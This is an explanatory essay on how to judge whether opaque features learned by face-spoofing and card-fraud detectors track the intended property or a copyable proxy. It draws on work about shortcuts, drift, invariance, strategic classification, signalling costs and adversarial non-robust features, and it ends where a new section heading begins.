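# How to tell whether an opaque learned signal tracks the intended property or an exploitable proxy

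## What a learned signal is meant to measure, and three ways it can fail

Many security systems depend on a detector, a machine-learning model that takes in data such as a face image or a payment record and scores how likely it is that a target property holds. The target property is whatever the builders want the model to detect, such as a live person in front of the camera in face login or fraud in card payments. Neither property appears directly in the data, so the model has to infer it from learned features, the input patterns it came to use through training. Those patterns may follow the property itself or only something that happened to accompany it.

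An impostor may try to fool face login by holding up a printed photograph of the account's owner, or a phone playing a video of them. ISO/IEC's *Biometric presentation attack detection* (2023), the international standard for testing defences against such attempts, calls this a presentation attack and calls ordinary good-faith use a bona fide presentation. A spoofing detector is a model that separates genuine biometric samples from copies, recordings and synthetic ones. *Foundation Models for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (Lorenz, George and Marcel, 2026) lists texture, colour and fine-grained frequency patterns among the cues that separate live skin from paper or a screen. A person could name some of these cues, but the image models in the study turn each face into a list of roughly 800 to 3,600 numbers with no assigned meanings. An opaque feature is a learned feature that people cannot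 readily perceive, name or explain.

Card payments work in much the same way. *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for the payment company Ant International in which every card payment triggers one scoring request. The system gathers the details of the payment and the past activity of the user, card and device. A model then returns a risk score, and a set of rules turns the score into a decision, all within a quarter of a second. The useful signal usually comes from a combination of fields. *CARTA* (Chandrahas, Munoz and Bellapu, 2026) gives the example of a $500 purchase, which is unremarkable by itself but can be highly suspicious at an unusual merchant, at an odd hour and from a rarely seen device. The CARTA model compresses each payment into 16 learned numbers, which are opaque features that other programs can reuse.

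Suppose a fraud model lowers its score when the paying device has appeared on the account before. A familiar device usually indicates an honest customer, but a thief may be holding the customer's phone. The familiar device is a proxy, meaning a feature that accompanies the target property in some data but can occur without it. Most useful features are proxies to some degree, so knowing when and why a given proxy fails matters more than knowing that it is one.

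### Training and labels

Researchers train a spoofing detector on recordings labelled as genuine or attack. They know the labels because they staged the scenes. Lorenz and colleagues used four public video collections, with attacks that include printed photographs and replays on phones and tablets. They took up to 20 frames from each video, cropped out the face and passed it through a large image model whose weights they kept fixed. They trained only a final layer, which computes a single score as a weighted sum of the model's outputs. Training adjusts the weights in this layer so that genuine samples score near 1 and attacks near 0. Other teams train the whole network, but their labels come from the same kind of recording. Because nothing in the procedure refers to skin or life, the detector can learn any pattern that separates genuine videos from attacks, including one that comes from the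 camera or the display.

Fraud models get their labels from what happens after the payment. In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) count a payment as positive if records show fraud or a chargeback. A chargeback is the reversal of a payment after the cardholder disputes it, and it can arrive months later. Positive examples are scarce (one of the three businesses had 732 for training), so they train the model in two stages. The first stage needs no labels. The model receives the older 60% of a customer's payment history and has to pick, from several candidates, the summary of what that customer did next. In the second stage, each business adjusts the model on its own labelled payments. The finished system ranks payments by score and intervenes on the riskiest 0.5%, because interventions also inconvenience honest customers.

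A chargeback is not the same as fraud. According to *Optimizing payments at scale*, the payment company Stripe's models separately estimate whether a payment will end in a fraudulent dispute and whether Stripe believes it to be fraudulent even if the bank is unlikely to dispute it. Chargebacks also miss any fraud that was blocked, because a payment that never went through cannot produce one. To get around this, Han and colleagues had three rival models score one business's payments for eight weeks without acting on the scores, then checked which payments turned out badly.

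### Reading the error rates

A detector can accept an attack or reject a genuine user. ISO/IEC defines APCER as the share of attacks of a given type that pass as genuine, and BPCER as the share of genuine presentations that the system classifies as attacks. *MS-MFAD* (2026) treats APCER as a measure of security and BPCER as a measure of usability. The model returns only a score, so someone has to choose a threshold, and moving it lowers one rate but raises the other.

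*FD-MAD* (2026) defines the equal error rate (EER) as the error rate at the threshold where the share of attacks accepted equals the share of genuine users rejected. At an EER of 5%, 5 in 100 attacks get through and 5 in 100 genuine users are turned away; an EER of 50% is chance. The average classification error rate (ACER) is the mean of the two rates at a threshold fixed beforehand. Lorenz and colleagues, for instance, chose their threshold on one part of the data and applied it unchanged to another. ACER is closer to real use because it includes the extra errors that occur when an old threshold no longer suits new data, which an EER computed afresh on the new data leaves out.

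*Diff-IrisPAD* (2026) notes that the ISO standard has deprecated ACER, although researchers still report it to compare their results with earlier work. The standard gives an example of how averages of this kind can mislead. One system stops every attack of nine types and none of the tenth, so it detects 90% overall. Another detects 85% of each type. The first system is less secure once an attacker learns about the tenth type, because that attack works every time. ISO/IEC therefore has evaluators rate each type of attack separately.

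AUC, the usual measure for fraud models, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. When fraud is rare, a poor model can still have a high AUC. Chandrahas and colleagues tested classifiers on two million synthetic card payments, of which 0.13% were fraudulent. Without the merchant's name, city and postcode, a standard classifier reached an AUC of 0.835. Its average precision, which summarises how much of what the model ranks highly is fraud, was only 0.022. When they restored the merchant fields in a simple coded form, AUC rose only to 0.871, but average precision rose to 0.411. Payment companies therefore often also track recall at a fixed budget, which is the share of all fraud found in, for example, the 0.5% of payments the model ranks as riskiest.

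### Shortcuts, copying and drift

A shortcut is a proxy that predicts the label because of how the training data was collected. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to distinguish pictures of stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to random guessing when the shapes swapped positions. It had learned to use location, whereas a person would have used shape. Both rules give the same answers on data from the original source, so no test on such data can distinguish them, however large it is. Real datasets also contain shortcuts. In fake-speech data, for example, *An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures*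 (2026) found that the dominant shortcut was in the stretches without speech.

In the first training stage of *TRIDENT-Seq*, a model trained on payment data has to recognise how a customer's history continues. If the wrong answers come from random customers, it can often succeed on volume alone, because a customer with three payments is easy to tell from one with three hundred. Han and colleagues compared random wrong answers with wrong answers from customers of similar activity. After the second stage, with a tenth of the labels, the model trained with random wrong answers caught 5.64% of the risk at the 0.5% budget, while the model trained with matched ones caught 24.62%. They attribute the gap to a shortcut. The gap is large, but they trained each version only once and did not directly examine which cues the model uses, so their explanation is plausible but untested.

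Copying is a different problem. The feature may be sound for everyone in the training data, but it fails when someone who lacks the target property learns to show it. Fraudsters do this when they "warm" an account, building up routine-looking activity before they misuse it. A long, routine payment history is associated with honest customers until dishonest ones start to produce it. How soon that happens depends on the imitation cost, meaning how hard it is for someone without the property to show the feature. More careful data collection would not have exposed the weakness in advance, since the attacks did not yet exist. ISO/IEC similarly holds that biometric error rates measured on one set of fakes do not carry over to another, and that current materials allow tens of thousands of distinct types of fake fingerprint.

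Drift is a change over time in the inputs or in how they relate to the target property. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) writes the joint probability of inputs X and label y at time t as a product:

P_t(X, y) = P_t(X) × P_t(y | X)

Either factor can change. Suppose more customers start shopping at night, but the fraction of night purchases that are fraudulent stays the same. Only P(X) has changed, which *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) calls virtual drift, and a night purchase is as good a warning as before. Now suppose honest night shopping doubles while the number of night-time frauds stays the same. The fraction falls, so P(y | X) has changed, and the feature has lost some of its value even though no attacker has acted. This is real drift, and it can go unnoticed for a while because fraud labels arrive late.

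Copying also changes P(y | X), so on the statistics alone it counts as drift. It belongs in a separate category because it has a different cause. An attacker has a motive to respond to whatever the retrained detector uses next, whereas shopping habits do not change in response to the detector.

### Opaque features and proxies are different things

Whether a feature has a name is not a reliable guide to whether it can be trusted. Geirhos and colleagues describe a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. It had learned to recognise which hospital a scan came from, for example by a metal token visible in the image, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. The token was easy to see and name, but it was still a bad proxy for pneumonia.

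The opposite case comes from eye medicine. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning* describes a model trained on 84,743 photographs of the back of the eye from the UK Biobank dataset. It told men from women with an AUC of 0.93, although clinicians know of no retinal difference that would let them do the same. On 252 photographs from an outside specialist eye centre, accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Most of the loss came from eyes with disease at the fovea, the small pit responsible for the sharpest vision. Accuracy was 69.4% in those eyes and 85.4% in healthy ones. If the model had relied on a quirk of how UK Biobank took its photographs, accuracy would probably have fallen further. The results roughly fit a real anatomical difference near the fovea. The outside sample is small, so the evidence is far from conclusive, but it suggests that the model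 uses a sound feature nobody can name.

Opaque features can also be proxies. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* examined models that predict blood measurements and other health variables from the same kind of photograph. After analysing men and women separately, the researchers concluded that the testosterone model was predicting sex. Because men have far more testosterone on average, predicting sex gives good guesses across a mixed population but would be of little use for comparing one man with another. Both eye models were opaque, and telling them apart required outside photographs for one and separate analysis of the sexes for the other.

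### How accuracy hides a lost signal

In an invented example, 900 of 1,000 login sessions are genuine and 100 are attacks. A cue appears in 95% of the genuine sessions and 5% of the attacks, and the system flags every session without it. The system therefore passes 855 genuine sessions and catches 95 attacks, for 950 correct decisions. Later, 80 of the 100 attacks carry the cue, while nothing has changed for genuine users.

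| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks caught | 95 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Genuine sessions flagged | 45 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Accuracy | 95% | 87.5% |
| ACER | 5% | 42.5% |
| AUC (ties count half) | 0.95 | 0.575 |
| Attacks among sessions with the cue | 5 of 860 (0.6%) | 80 of 935 (8.6%) |

With an AUC of 0.575, the system has lost nearly all of its signal, and its accuracy of 87.5% is lower than the 90% it would score by flagging nobody. An operator could easily miss this, because the accuracy alone suggests a small decline and the drop in flagged sessions from 140 to 65 could pass for a month with fewer attacks. The table would look the same if attackers had copied the cue, if the cue had been a shortcut in the original recordings, or if the mix of attacks had drifted.

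Accuracy becomes less informative as attacks become rarer. With 9,900 genuine sessions and the same 100 attacks, the same change lowers accuracy only from 95% to 94.25%. Card fraud is rarer still, and *Minimizing the Societal Cost of Credit Card Fraud* (2019) notes that a model that ignores fraud entirely can be well over 99% accurate.

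## Theory of when a signal survives imitation

Two detectors can rely on different features and still score equally well on held-out data, which are labelled examples from the training source that were not used for training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified when it can return many models with about the same held-out score. Arbitrary details, such as the random numbers that set a network's starting weights, then determine which model it returns.

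A simple epidemic model shows how this happens. Let β be the rate at which an infected person passes on a disease, and D the number of days they stay infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow at the rate β − 1/D. Both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.45 with D = 4 give a growth rate of 0.2 per day. Early case counts determine only the growth rate, so they cannot distinguish the two pairs. D'Amour and colleagues give an example in which two such pairs fit the early data identically but predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

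They found the same problem when they trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test images, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary images did not reliably predict its score on corrupted ones.

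Another of their experiments is closer to face login. They trained ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, then tested them on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. The copies' AUCs varied more on these images than on the standard test set. The new-camera set had only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard set, but the extra variation was still unlikely to be chance in a statistical test that accounted for the smaller size (p = 0.007).

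The copies failed in different ways, so the training data must not have fully determined which features each model learned. If the data had forced every model into one shortcut, the copies should have failed in the same way. A company that has checked which cues its spoofing detector uses may therefore find that retraining changes them, even with the same data and the same test score.

### What invariance adds

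One way to narrow the choice is to collect data under several conditions and keep only the features whose relation to the label stays the same. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls these conditions environments and illustrates the idea with pictures of cows. In one country 80% of the cows might stand on green pasture, and in another 90%. Grass predicts cows in both countries, but to different degrees, whereas the shape of a cow does not depend on the country. Researchers usually shuffle data from all environments together, which destroys the information about what varies between them.

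Their method splits a model into a part Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a final classifier w, which turns the features into a decision. With R^e as the error in environment e, it solves:

minimise Σ_e R^e(w ∘ Φ), subject to w being the best classifier on top of Φ in every environment e

A feature that deserves more weight in one environment than in another breaks the condition, so the method should drop it.

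"Invariant Risk Minimization" tested its method on the task of telling low handwritten digits from high ones. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels at random, so that shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. They also coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test, while the invariance method reached 70.8% and 66.9%. No one had to identify colour as the problem for the method to work, which makes it attractive for opaque features. However, the researchers had built the training environments to differ in how often colour agreed with the label, which is the kind of difference the method needs.

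*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) derives how many training environments the method needs. In its model, each input mixes invariant features with d_e environmental features, whose relation to the label changes between environments. If all the relations are linear, the method is guaranteed to find the invariant features only when there are more than d_e training environments. With d_e or fewer, some solution that uses environmental features also satisfies the invariance condition and has a lower training error than the correct one.

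Suppose a team records faces in two studios. Screen glare separates attacks from genuine faces by 1 unit in the first studio and 3 in the second, while blurred edges separate them by 3 units in the first and 1 in the second. The noise is the same throughout. Neither cue is stable, but their sum separates the classes by 4 units in both studios, so it appears invariant. The sum would still fail to detect an attack that used a sharp screen with no glare. Real face data has far more than two unstable cues and few environments. The face-spoofing study by Lorenz, George and Marcel, for example, drew on four public collections.

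The result is worse for nonlinear models such as deep networks. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a model that behaves like the ideal invariant model near the training environments and like an ordinarily trained model elsewhere. The number of samples needed to tell it apart from the ideal model could grow exponentially with d_e. In a new environment where the environmental features point in the opposite direction, it can get almost every case wrong. This proves that such a model exists but not that training would find it, and in the coloured digits experiment two environments were enough.

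Data from more environments cannot solve the problem of copying, because a cue may be stable in every recorded dataset until someone starts to copy it.

### When people respond to the rule

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) treats copying as a game in which the classifier moves first. In its example, a school considers the number of books in a child's home because that number predicts success. The school publishes its rule. Parents whose children would be rejected compare the value of a place with the price of more books, and some buy books that nobody reads. The school then applies its rule to the new book counts. A decision is correct if it matches what the child deserved before the purchases.

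Let f(z) be 1 if the rule accepts someone with features z and −1 if it rejects them, and let c(x, z) be the cost of changing features x into z. The best response of a person who starts at x is:

Δ(x) = argmax_z [ f(z) − c(x, z) ]

Moving from rejection to acceptance raises f by 2, so a rejected person finds the cheapest features that the rule accepts, adopts them if they cost less than 2, and otherwise changes nothing. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) lets f be 0 or 1 and multiplies it by a benefit β, so the person changes when the cheapest accepted features cost less than β. This version is easier to use with amounts of money.

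Hardt and colleagues argue that secrecy is not a robust defence, because details leak and outsiders can learn about a rule from its decisions. The game may therefore apply to spoofing detectors even though their operators do not publish their rules. Opacity gives no better protection, because a sufficiently faithful copy of a face will also carry features that neither the attacker nor the operator could name.

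If the rule's designer knows what gaming costs, they can allow for it in advance. Suppose a lender wants to accept everyone with a score of at least 60. If acceptance is worth $200 to an applicant and each extra point costs $10, anyone can profitably gain up to 20 points. The lender can therefore set the threshold at 80, which only people who start at 60 or above can profitably reach. Shrivastava and colleagues prove that for linear rules and costs of this kind, the higher threshold gives the same decisions as the original would have given without gaming.

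Raising the threshold works when everyone adapts to it and finds adapting equally hard. Genuine users of face login do not practise looking more alive, so a higher threshold would lock out more of them.

There is probably no efficient general method for finding the best rule. Hardt and colleagues found efficient algorithms for simple cost structures, such as the price of extra books, but showed that the general problem is NP-hard even to approximate closely. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the hardness result to rules that are only locally optimal, meaning that no small change improves them. No algorithm can always find such a rule in polynomial time unless the complexity classes P and PLS are equal, which would be surprising. Both results concern the worst case, so good rules may still be easy to find in a particular market.

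Hardt and colleagues also tried their approach on review spam from a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier even when spammers gamed the system only slightly. In one of their examples, a spam message contains a link to malware, and deleting the link would defeat the message's purpose. Hiding some fraud cues may defeat the purpose of the fraud in the same way. A thief who buys only what the cardholder usually buys will look normal but may gain little of value.

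### Gaming, improvement and the direction of cause

Some people respond to a rule by becoming what it is looking for. Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, describe a software company that favours applicants who contribute to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, the rule raises the skill of those who respond to it. If skilled engineers merely tend to contribute more, the extra contributions raise an applicant's score and leave their skill where it was. With Y as the target property, the improvement that a rule f produces is:

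I(f) = E[Y after people respond to f] − E[Y]

They say that a rule encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming if it is not.

A designer has to know what causes what to distinguish a signal that tracks the intended property from an exploitable proxy. Miller and colleagues prove this by showing that anyone who could always design a rule that improves the target, or tell when none exists, could also discover causal directions. Suppose two variables are related, one is the target, and people can easily change only the other. If some rule improves the target, then the variable people can change is a cause of it, and if no rule does, the target is a cause of that variable. Passive observation generally cannot settle the direction, so the designer needs experiments or outside knowledge.

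*The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment* (Góis, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) shows what a designer can gain by using only causal features. Its example is a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Income may affect repayment directly, while education may only be correlated with it because both depend on social background. The paper proves that, under certain assumptions, some rule based only on causes makes no errors once applicants are willing to put enough effort into changing their features, and still makes none if they become willing to do more. The rule is demanding, so applicants who fall short raise their income until they can actually repay. A rule that also rewards education encourages them to put effort into something that doesn't affect repayment. One assumption is that every doubtful applicant could become a safe one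 with a limited amount of effort. The experiments used only synthetic data.

That assumption fails for face login, because no amount of effort can turn a photograph into a live person. Being alive causes a pulse, small movements and the way skin reflects light, but imitating these does not make something alive. Fraud is mostly similar. A thief's control of a card leads to transactions from unfamiliar devices and at odd hours, but using a familiar device would not make the thief's transactions legitimate. Shrivastava and colleagues assume that the probability of a good outcome, given someone's features, stays the same after people change those features. This is plausible for a borrower who builds up savings. For face login, it would mean that making a mask reflect light like skin also makes the mask more likely to be alive.

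Invariance has the same difficulty with effects. Arjovsky and colleagues give an example in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂, and the task is to predict Y. Using X₁ alone, the best weight is 1 in every environment. Using both, the best weights depend on how noisy X₁ and Y are:

| Variance of the noise in X₁ and Y | Best weight on the cause X₁ | Best weight on the effect X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 |
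| 20 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The effect, X₂, is the better predictor, but its weight is unstable, and an intervention could set X₂ to a million without changing Y. In this framework, a rule stays reliable under all such interventions only if it uses only the direct causes of the target. A face image contains no causes of being alive, so a spoofing detector that followed this advice literally would have no features to use.

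Arjovsky and colleagues consider a way around this. In many image tasks the label is a person's judgement of the picture, so the picture causes the label. This does not help with spoofing or fraud, where the labels do not come from anyone's judgement of the input. They mention a similar exception, an X-ray whose label comes from a biopsy.

A detector therefore has to rely on effects, which can be good evidence. Rosenfeld and colleagues do not call a correlation spurious when the label causes the feature. But an effect is weaker evidence when something else can also produce it, so it is useful to ask whether anyone can produce the effect without the cause, and what resources that would take.

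Miller and colleagues give an example in which a rule looks only at an effect of the target property, yet people respond by improving the property itself, because changing the cause and the effect together is easier than changing the effect alone. An ideal liveness cue would work the same way, in that presenting a live person would be the easiest way to produce it. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) cites an earlier result that a rule can encourage improvement only if some way of improving is more efficient than every way of gaming. This condition is hard to check in security because it covers methods of faking that nobody has invented yet.

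### What keeps a signal informative

Economists studied this question before it arose in machine learning. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked why employers should take notice of education if anyone can acquire it. He called characteristics that people can alter signals, and those they cannot alter, such as age, indices. The distinction is less firm on camera, because someone who cannot choose their face can still choose what to put in front of the lens.

 

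Spence's condition is that the signal must cost less for people who have the property. In his numerical example, one group of workers produces 1 and another produces 2. A level y of education costs the less productive group y and the more productive group y/2. It does not make anyone more productive. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a level y* and 1 to everyone else. Less productive workers stay away if 1 > 2 − y*, and more productive workers sign up if 2 − y*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when:

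1 < y* < 2

At y* = 0.8 the signal fails even though it still costs the less productive group twice as much. They would net 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 by getting the education, more than the 1 they would earn without it, so everyone gets it and the employer learns nothing. A difference in cost is necessary but not enough, because the cost to people without the property must also exceed what they gain. Raising y* from 1.1 to 1.9 separates the groups no better, but it increases the more productive group's cost from 0.55 to 0.95. Extra login checks can burden honest customers in the same way.

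In Spence's model, employers learn how productive people are after hiring them and correct any mistaken beliefs. Security teams get weaker feedback because chargebacks arrive late and a successful face spoof may never be detected.

### Two cues and a new tool

In this invented example, passing a face check is worth $200 to an impostor. Cue A costs $5 to copy and cue B costs $300, while genuine users show both for free. Later, a new tool cuts the cost of copying cue B to $150.

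| | Cue A | Cue B, before the tool | Cue B, after the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of passing | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| Cost of copying | $5 | $300 | $150 |
| Impostor's net gain | $195 | −$100 | $50 |
| Best response | Copy | Stay away | Copy |

Suppose the training recordings date from before anyone copied either cue, so that every genuine session shows both and no attack shows either. A model that uses A and a model that uses B get the same perfect score. Both cues are also equally stable across studios and cameras, so both would pass an invariance test. They differ only in how hard they are to copy. When the tool for copying B arrives, B fails although nothing about genuine users has changed, and a team that monitors only genuine sessions would see no difference.

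B can also fail without a new tool. If accounts come to hold enough money that passing is worth $400, copying B for $300 becomes profitable. Unlike the rules based on causes that Góis and colleagues studied, a rule based on a copyable effect cannot withstand such an increase in the value of passing.

Requiring both cues helps very little. If the costs add together, an impostor pays $305 before the tool and $155 after it, and $155 is still less than $200. A second cue that also cost $150 would bring the total to $300 and restore the protection, unless one tool could produce both cues at once.

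The cost per attempt also depends on scale. A $15,000 tool costs $150 per account if an attacker uses it on 100 accounts, and $15 if they use it on 1,000. A realistic estimate therefore requires field data on what attackers pay and how often they reuse their tools. It also requires knowing which cue an attacker has to copy. If a detector relies on an opaque feature, its operators may be unable to tell whether it is as cheap to copy as A or as expensive as B.

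## Studies of unnamed features and of probes inside models

Experiments on image classifiers show that patterns invisible to people can carry real information about the label, so an opaque feature that a detector relies on may be more than memorised noise. Researchers still disagree about what kind of information these patterns carry.

### Patterns that look like noise

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a model misclassify it. In an image, the alteration can be too faint to see. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued that the alterations work by changing patterns that do predict the label. Models use these patterns because ordinary training rewards anything that improves accuracy. Earlier work tended to treat the misclassifications as aberrations.

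They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

A feature is robustly useful if it still agrees with the label after the most damaging change δ from a permitted set, such as all changes below a certain size:

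E[min_δ y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

A non-robust feature predicts the label on untouched inputs, but a small change can reverse it.

An invented example shows how a feature can be invisible and still predict almost perfectly. Suppose an image has 10,000 pixels with brightness from 0 to 1. In one class, half of the pixels are 0.01 brighter than average and the other half are 0.01 darker. In the other class, the pattern is reversed. Each pixel also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1, so no single pixel reveals much. A model can take each pixel's difference from average brightness, flip the sign for the half that is darker in the first class, and average all 10,000 values. This gives about +0.01 for one class and −0.01 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.001, so the classes hardly ever overlap. But shifting each pixel by 0.02 toward the opposite pattern, about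 5 of the 255 brightness steps in a normal image file, turns one class into the other.

To find out whether real photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues used an ordinary classifier to build a training set. For each image, they chose a target class, altered the image slightly until the classifier assigned it to that class, and gave it that label. A picture might still look like a dog but have the label "cat". They then trained a new model on these pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

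| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 is a collection of small photographs in ten classes, so random guessing would score 10%. The models scored far higher, even though their training labels would have looked wrong to a person.

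The alterations may also have changed visible features slightly, and the new model could have learned from those changes. Ilyas and colleagues cite a follow-up that found a small effect of this kind when the labels were random. That effect cannot explain the last row of the table. There, all dogs might be labeled "cat", so a model that learned what dogs look like would call a normal dog a cat. Learning visible features therefore lowered the score, but the model still got 43.7% right.

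The patterns predict the labels of photographs the model has never seen, so they are more than memorised noise. They may still have nothing to do with the dogs or cats themselves, because the test photographs came from the same collection as the training photographs, and a shortcut like the positions of the stars and moons would also predict their labels.

"Invisible" may also be too strong a word. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes a study in which people guessed which labels a computer would give to adversarial images and did better than chance on most of them. The paper accepts that the features are useful for prediction and suggests that people may miss them because human eyesight is less acute, or because people cannot take in fine patterns spread across a whole image.

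### Whether such patterns are real features

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* that predicting a label is not enough to make a feature useful. Their example is a backdoor, such as a meaningless patch that would predict a class perfectly if someone stamped it on every training picture of that class. They count a feature as useful only if several different training methods can learn from it.

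They compared ordinary training on labels with three methods that use no labels. One learns to match two altered copies of the same picture, another fills in hidden patches, and a third removes added noise. They trained each method on images that contained mainly robust or mainly non-robust features, then measured how well a simple classifier fitted on top could separate the classes. They divided each score by the same method's score with normal images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. Adversarial examples also transferred well between label-trained networks with different designs, but poorly between networks trained by different methods.

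These results do not contradict the relabelling experiment. Learning to fill in missing patches does little to preserve a faint pattern that mainly helps predict labels, so the pattern may disappear even if it is predictive. Whether such a pattern counts as a real feature is partly a matter of definition, but a spoofing detector learns from labels, so it can come to depend on the pattern either way.

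Some adversarial alterations do not seem to use any pattern in the data. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the relabelling experiment on CIFAR-10 and got 62.0% accuracy with random labels and 33.4% with fixed ones. They then made alterations that fooled one network but did not affect a group of identically trained networks. Models trained on those images scored 11.3% and 7.8%, about as well as guessing.

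The researchers also flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured both kinds of altered image. Ordinary adversarial images kept their false class 95.1% of the time. Images that fooled only one network kept theirs 3.9% of the time, and in 85.7% of cases the network went back to the correct answer. Crawford and colleagues conclude that alterations that fool only one network exploit that network's blind spots, and that real cases probably lie on a spectrum between blind spots and fragile features.

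This suggests checking an opaque feature by seeing whether separately trained copies of a detector all respond to it. If they do, the feature probably comes from the data. If only one copy does, the feature is more likely to be an accident of training, like the differences among the 50 image classifiers that varied only in their random seed. The check cannot distinguish a sound feature from a shortcut, because every copy can learn the same shortcut.

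Removing fragile patterns from training data has turned out to be difficult. Ilyas and colleagues built a second training set from the features of an adversarially trained model, which is trained on adversarial examples and so learns to rely on patterns that survive small changes. Ordinary training on that set produced a model with some resistance to attack. When Crawford and colleagues repeated this, the new model classified 42.2% of images correctly under a weak attack, compared with 3.7% for a normal model. Under a stronger attack it classified only 2.0% correctly, compared with 61.6% for an adversarially trained model. Crawford and colleagues found that fragile features had re-emerged in the new model even though its training images came from a robust one.

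### Where the dispute stands

Researchers have not yet agreed on why adversarial examples exist. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) propose that the cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap slightly. Each active feature then also slightly activates the features it overlaps with. This rarely matters on normal inputs, because few features are active at once.

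An attacker can raise a target feature by raising many other features that each overlap with it slightly. If feature i overlaps with the target by ε_i and the attacker raises it by δ_i, the target rises by Σ δ_i ε_i. If 50 features each overlap with the target by 0.1 and each rise by 0.2, the target rises by 50 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1, although each feature contributes only 0.02.

Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that had to represent 100 features with 20 units. Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. In a standard image network, they could measure superposition only indirectly and could not change it, so they could not show that it causes the vulnerability there.

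Their theory offers another explanation for the relabelling experiment. The faint alterations might work because they activate mixtures of useful features inside the first network, and a new network could learn something useful from those mixtures. The pattern would then reflect how the first network stores what it has learned, and might not correspond to anything in real dogs and cats.

For a detector in use, it matters more whether such features keep working when conditions change. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the relabelling experiment on five sets of medical images. Models that learned only from non-robust features scored well above chance on all five. On tissue slides they reached a balanced accuracy (the average of per-class accuracies) of 59.24%, where guessing would give 11%. The researchers also compared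 ordinary models, which can use every feature, with adversarially trained ones on images altered by noise, blur, compression and contrast changes.

| Images and model | Normal test images | Corrupted test images |
|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, ordinary model | 88.55% | 24.89% |
| Tissue slides, adversarially trained | 76.08% | 45.78% |
| Retinal scans, ordinary model | 82.90% | 27.72% |
| Retinal scans, adversarially trained | 72.60% | 60.90% |

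Anyone who looked only at the normal test images would choose the ordinary model, which is much worse on the corrupted ones. The exception was pneumonia detection on chest X-rays, where adversarial training did not give the best result on corrupted images and the model with only non-robust features still performed strongly. A model that is vulnerable to deliberate attack is therefore not always vulnerable to blur or noise. The images were only 32 by 32 pixels and the corruptions were artificial, so results could differ on data from another hospital.

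Fragile features may also mislead a model when nobody has altered the image. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on 50,000 photographs. On 10.00% of them, only the ordinary network was right, and on 4.28%, only the adversarially trained network was. When the researchers removed fine detail from the photographs that only the adversarially trained network had got right, the ordinary network classified 31.8% of them correctly. They infer that the fine detail had misled it.

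That figure probably overstates the effect, because the researchers selected photographs that the ordinary network got wrong. Its accuracy therefore started at zero, and changing the images could only raise it. In a more informative second experiment, they transplanted the fine detail from misleading photographs onto ones that both networks classified correctly, and the original error reappeared in only 0.17% of cases. The detail misled the network only in combination with the rest of its original picture. If spoofing detectors work in the same way, an operator could not compile a list of bad patterns and filter them out.

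### Sex in retinal photographs

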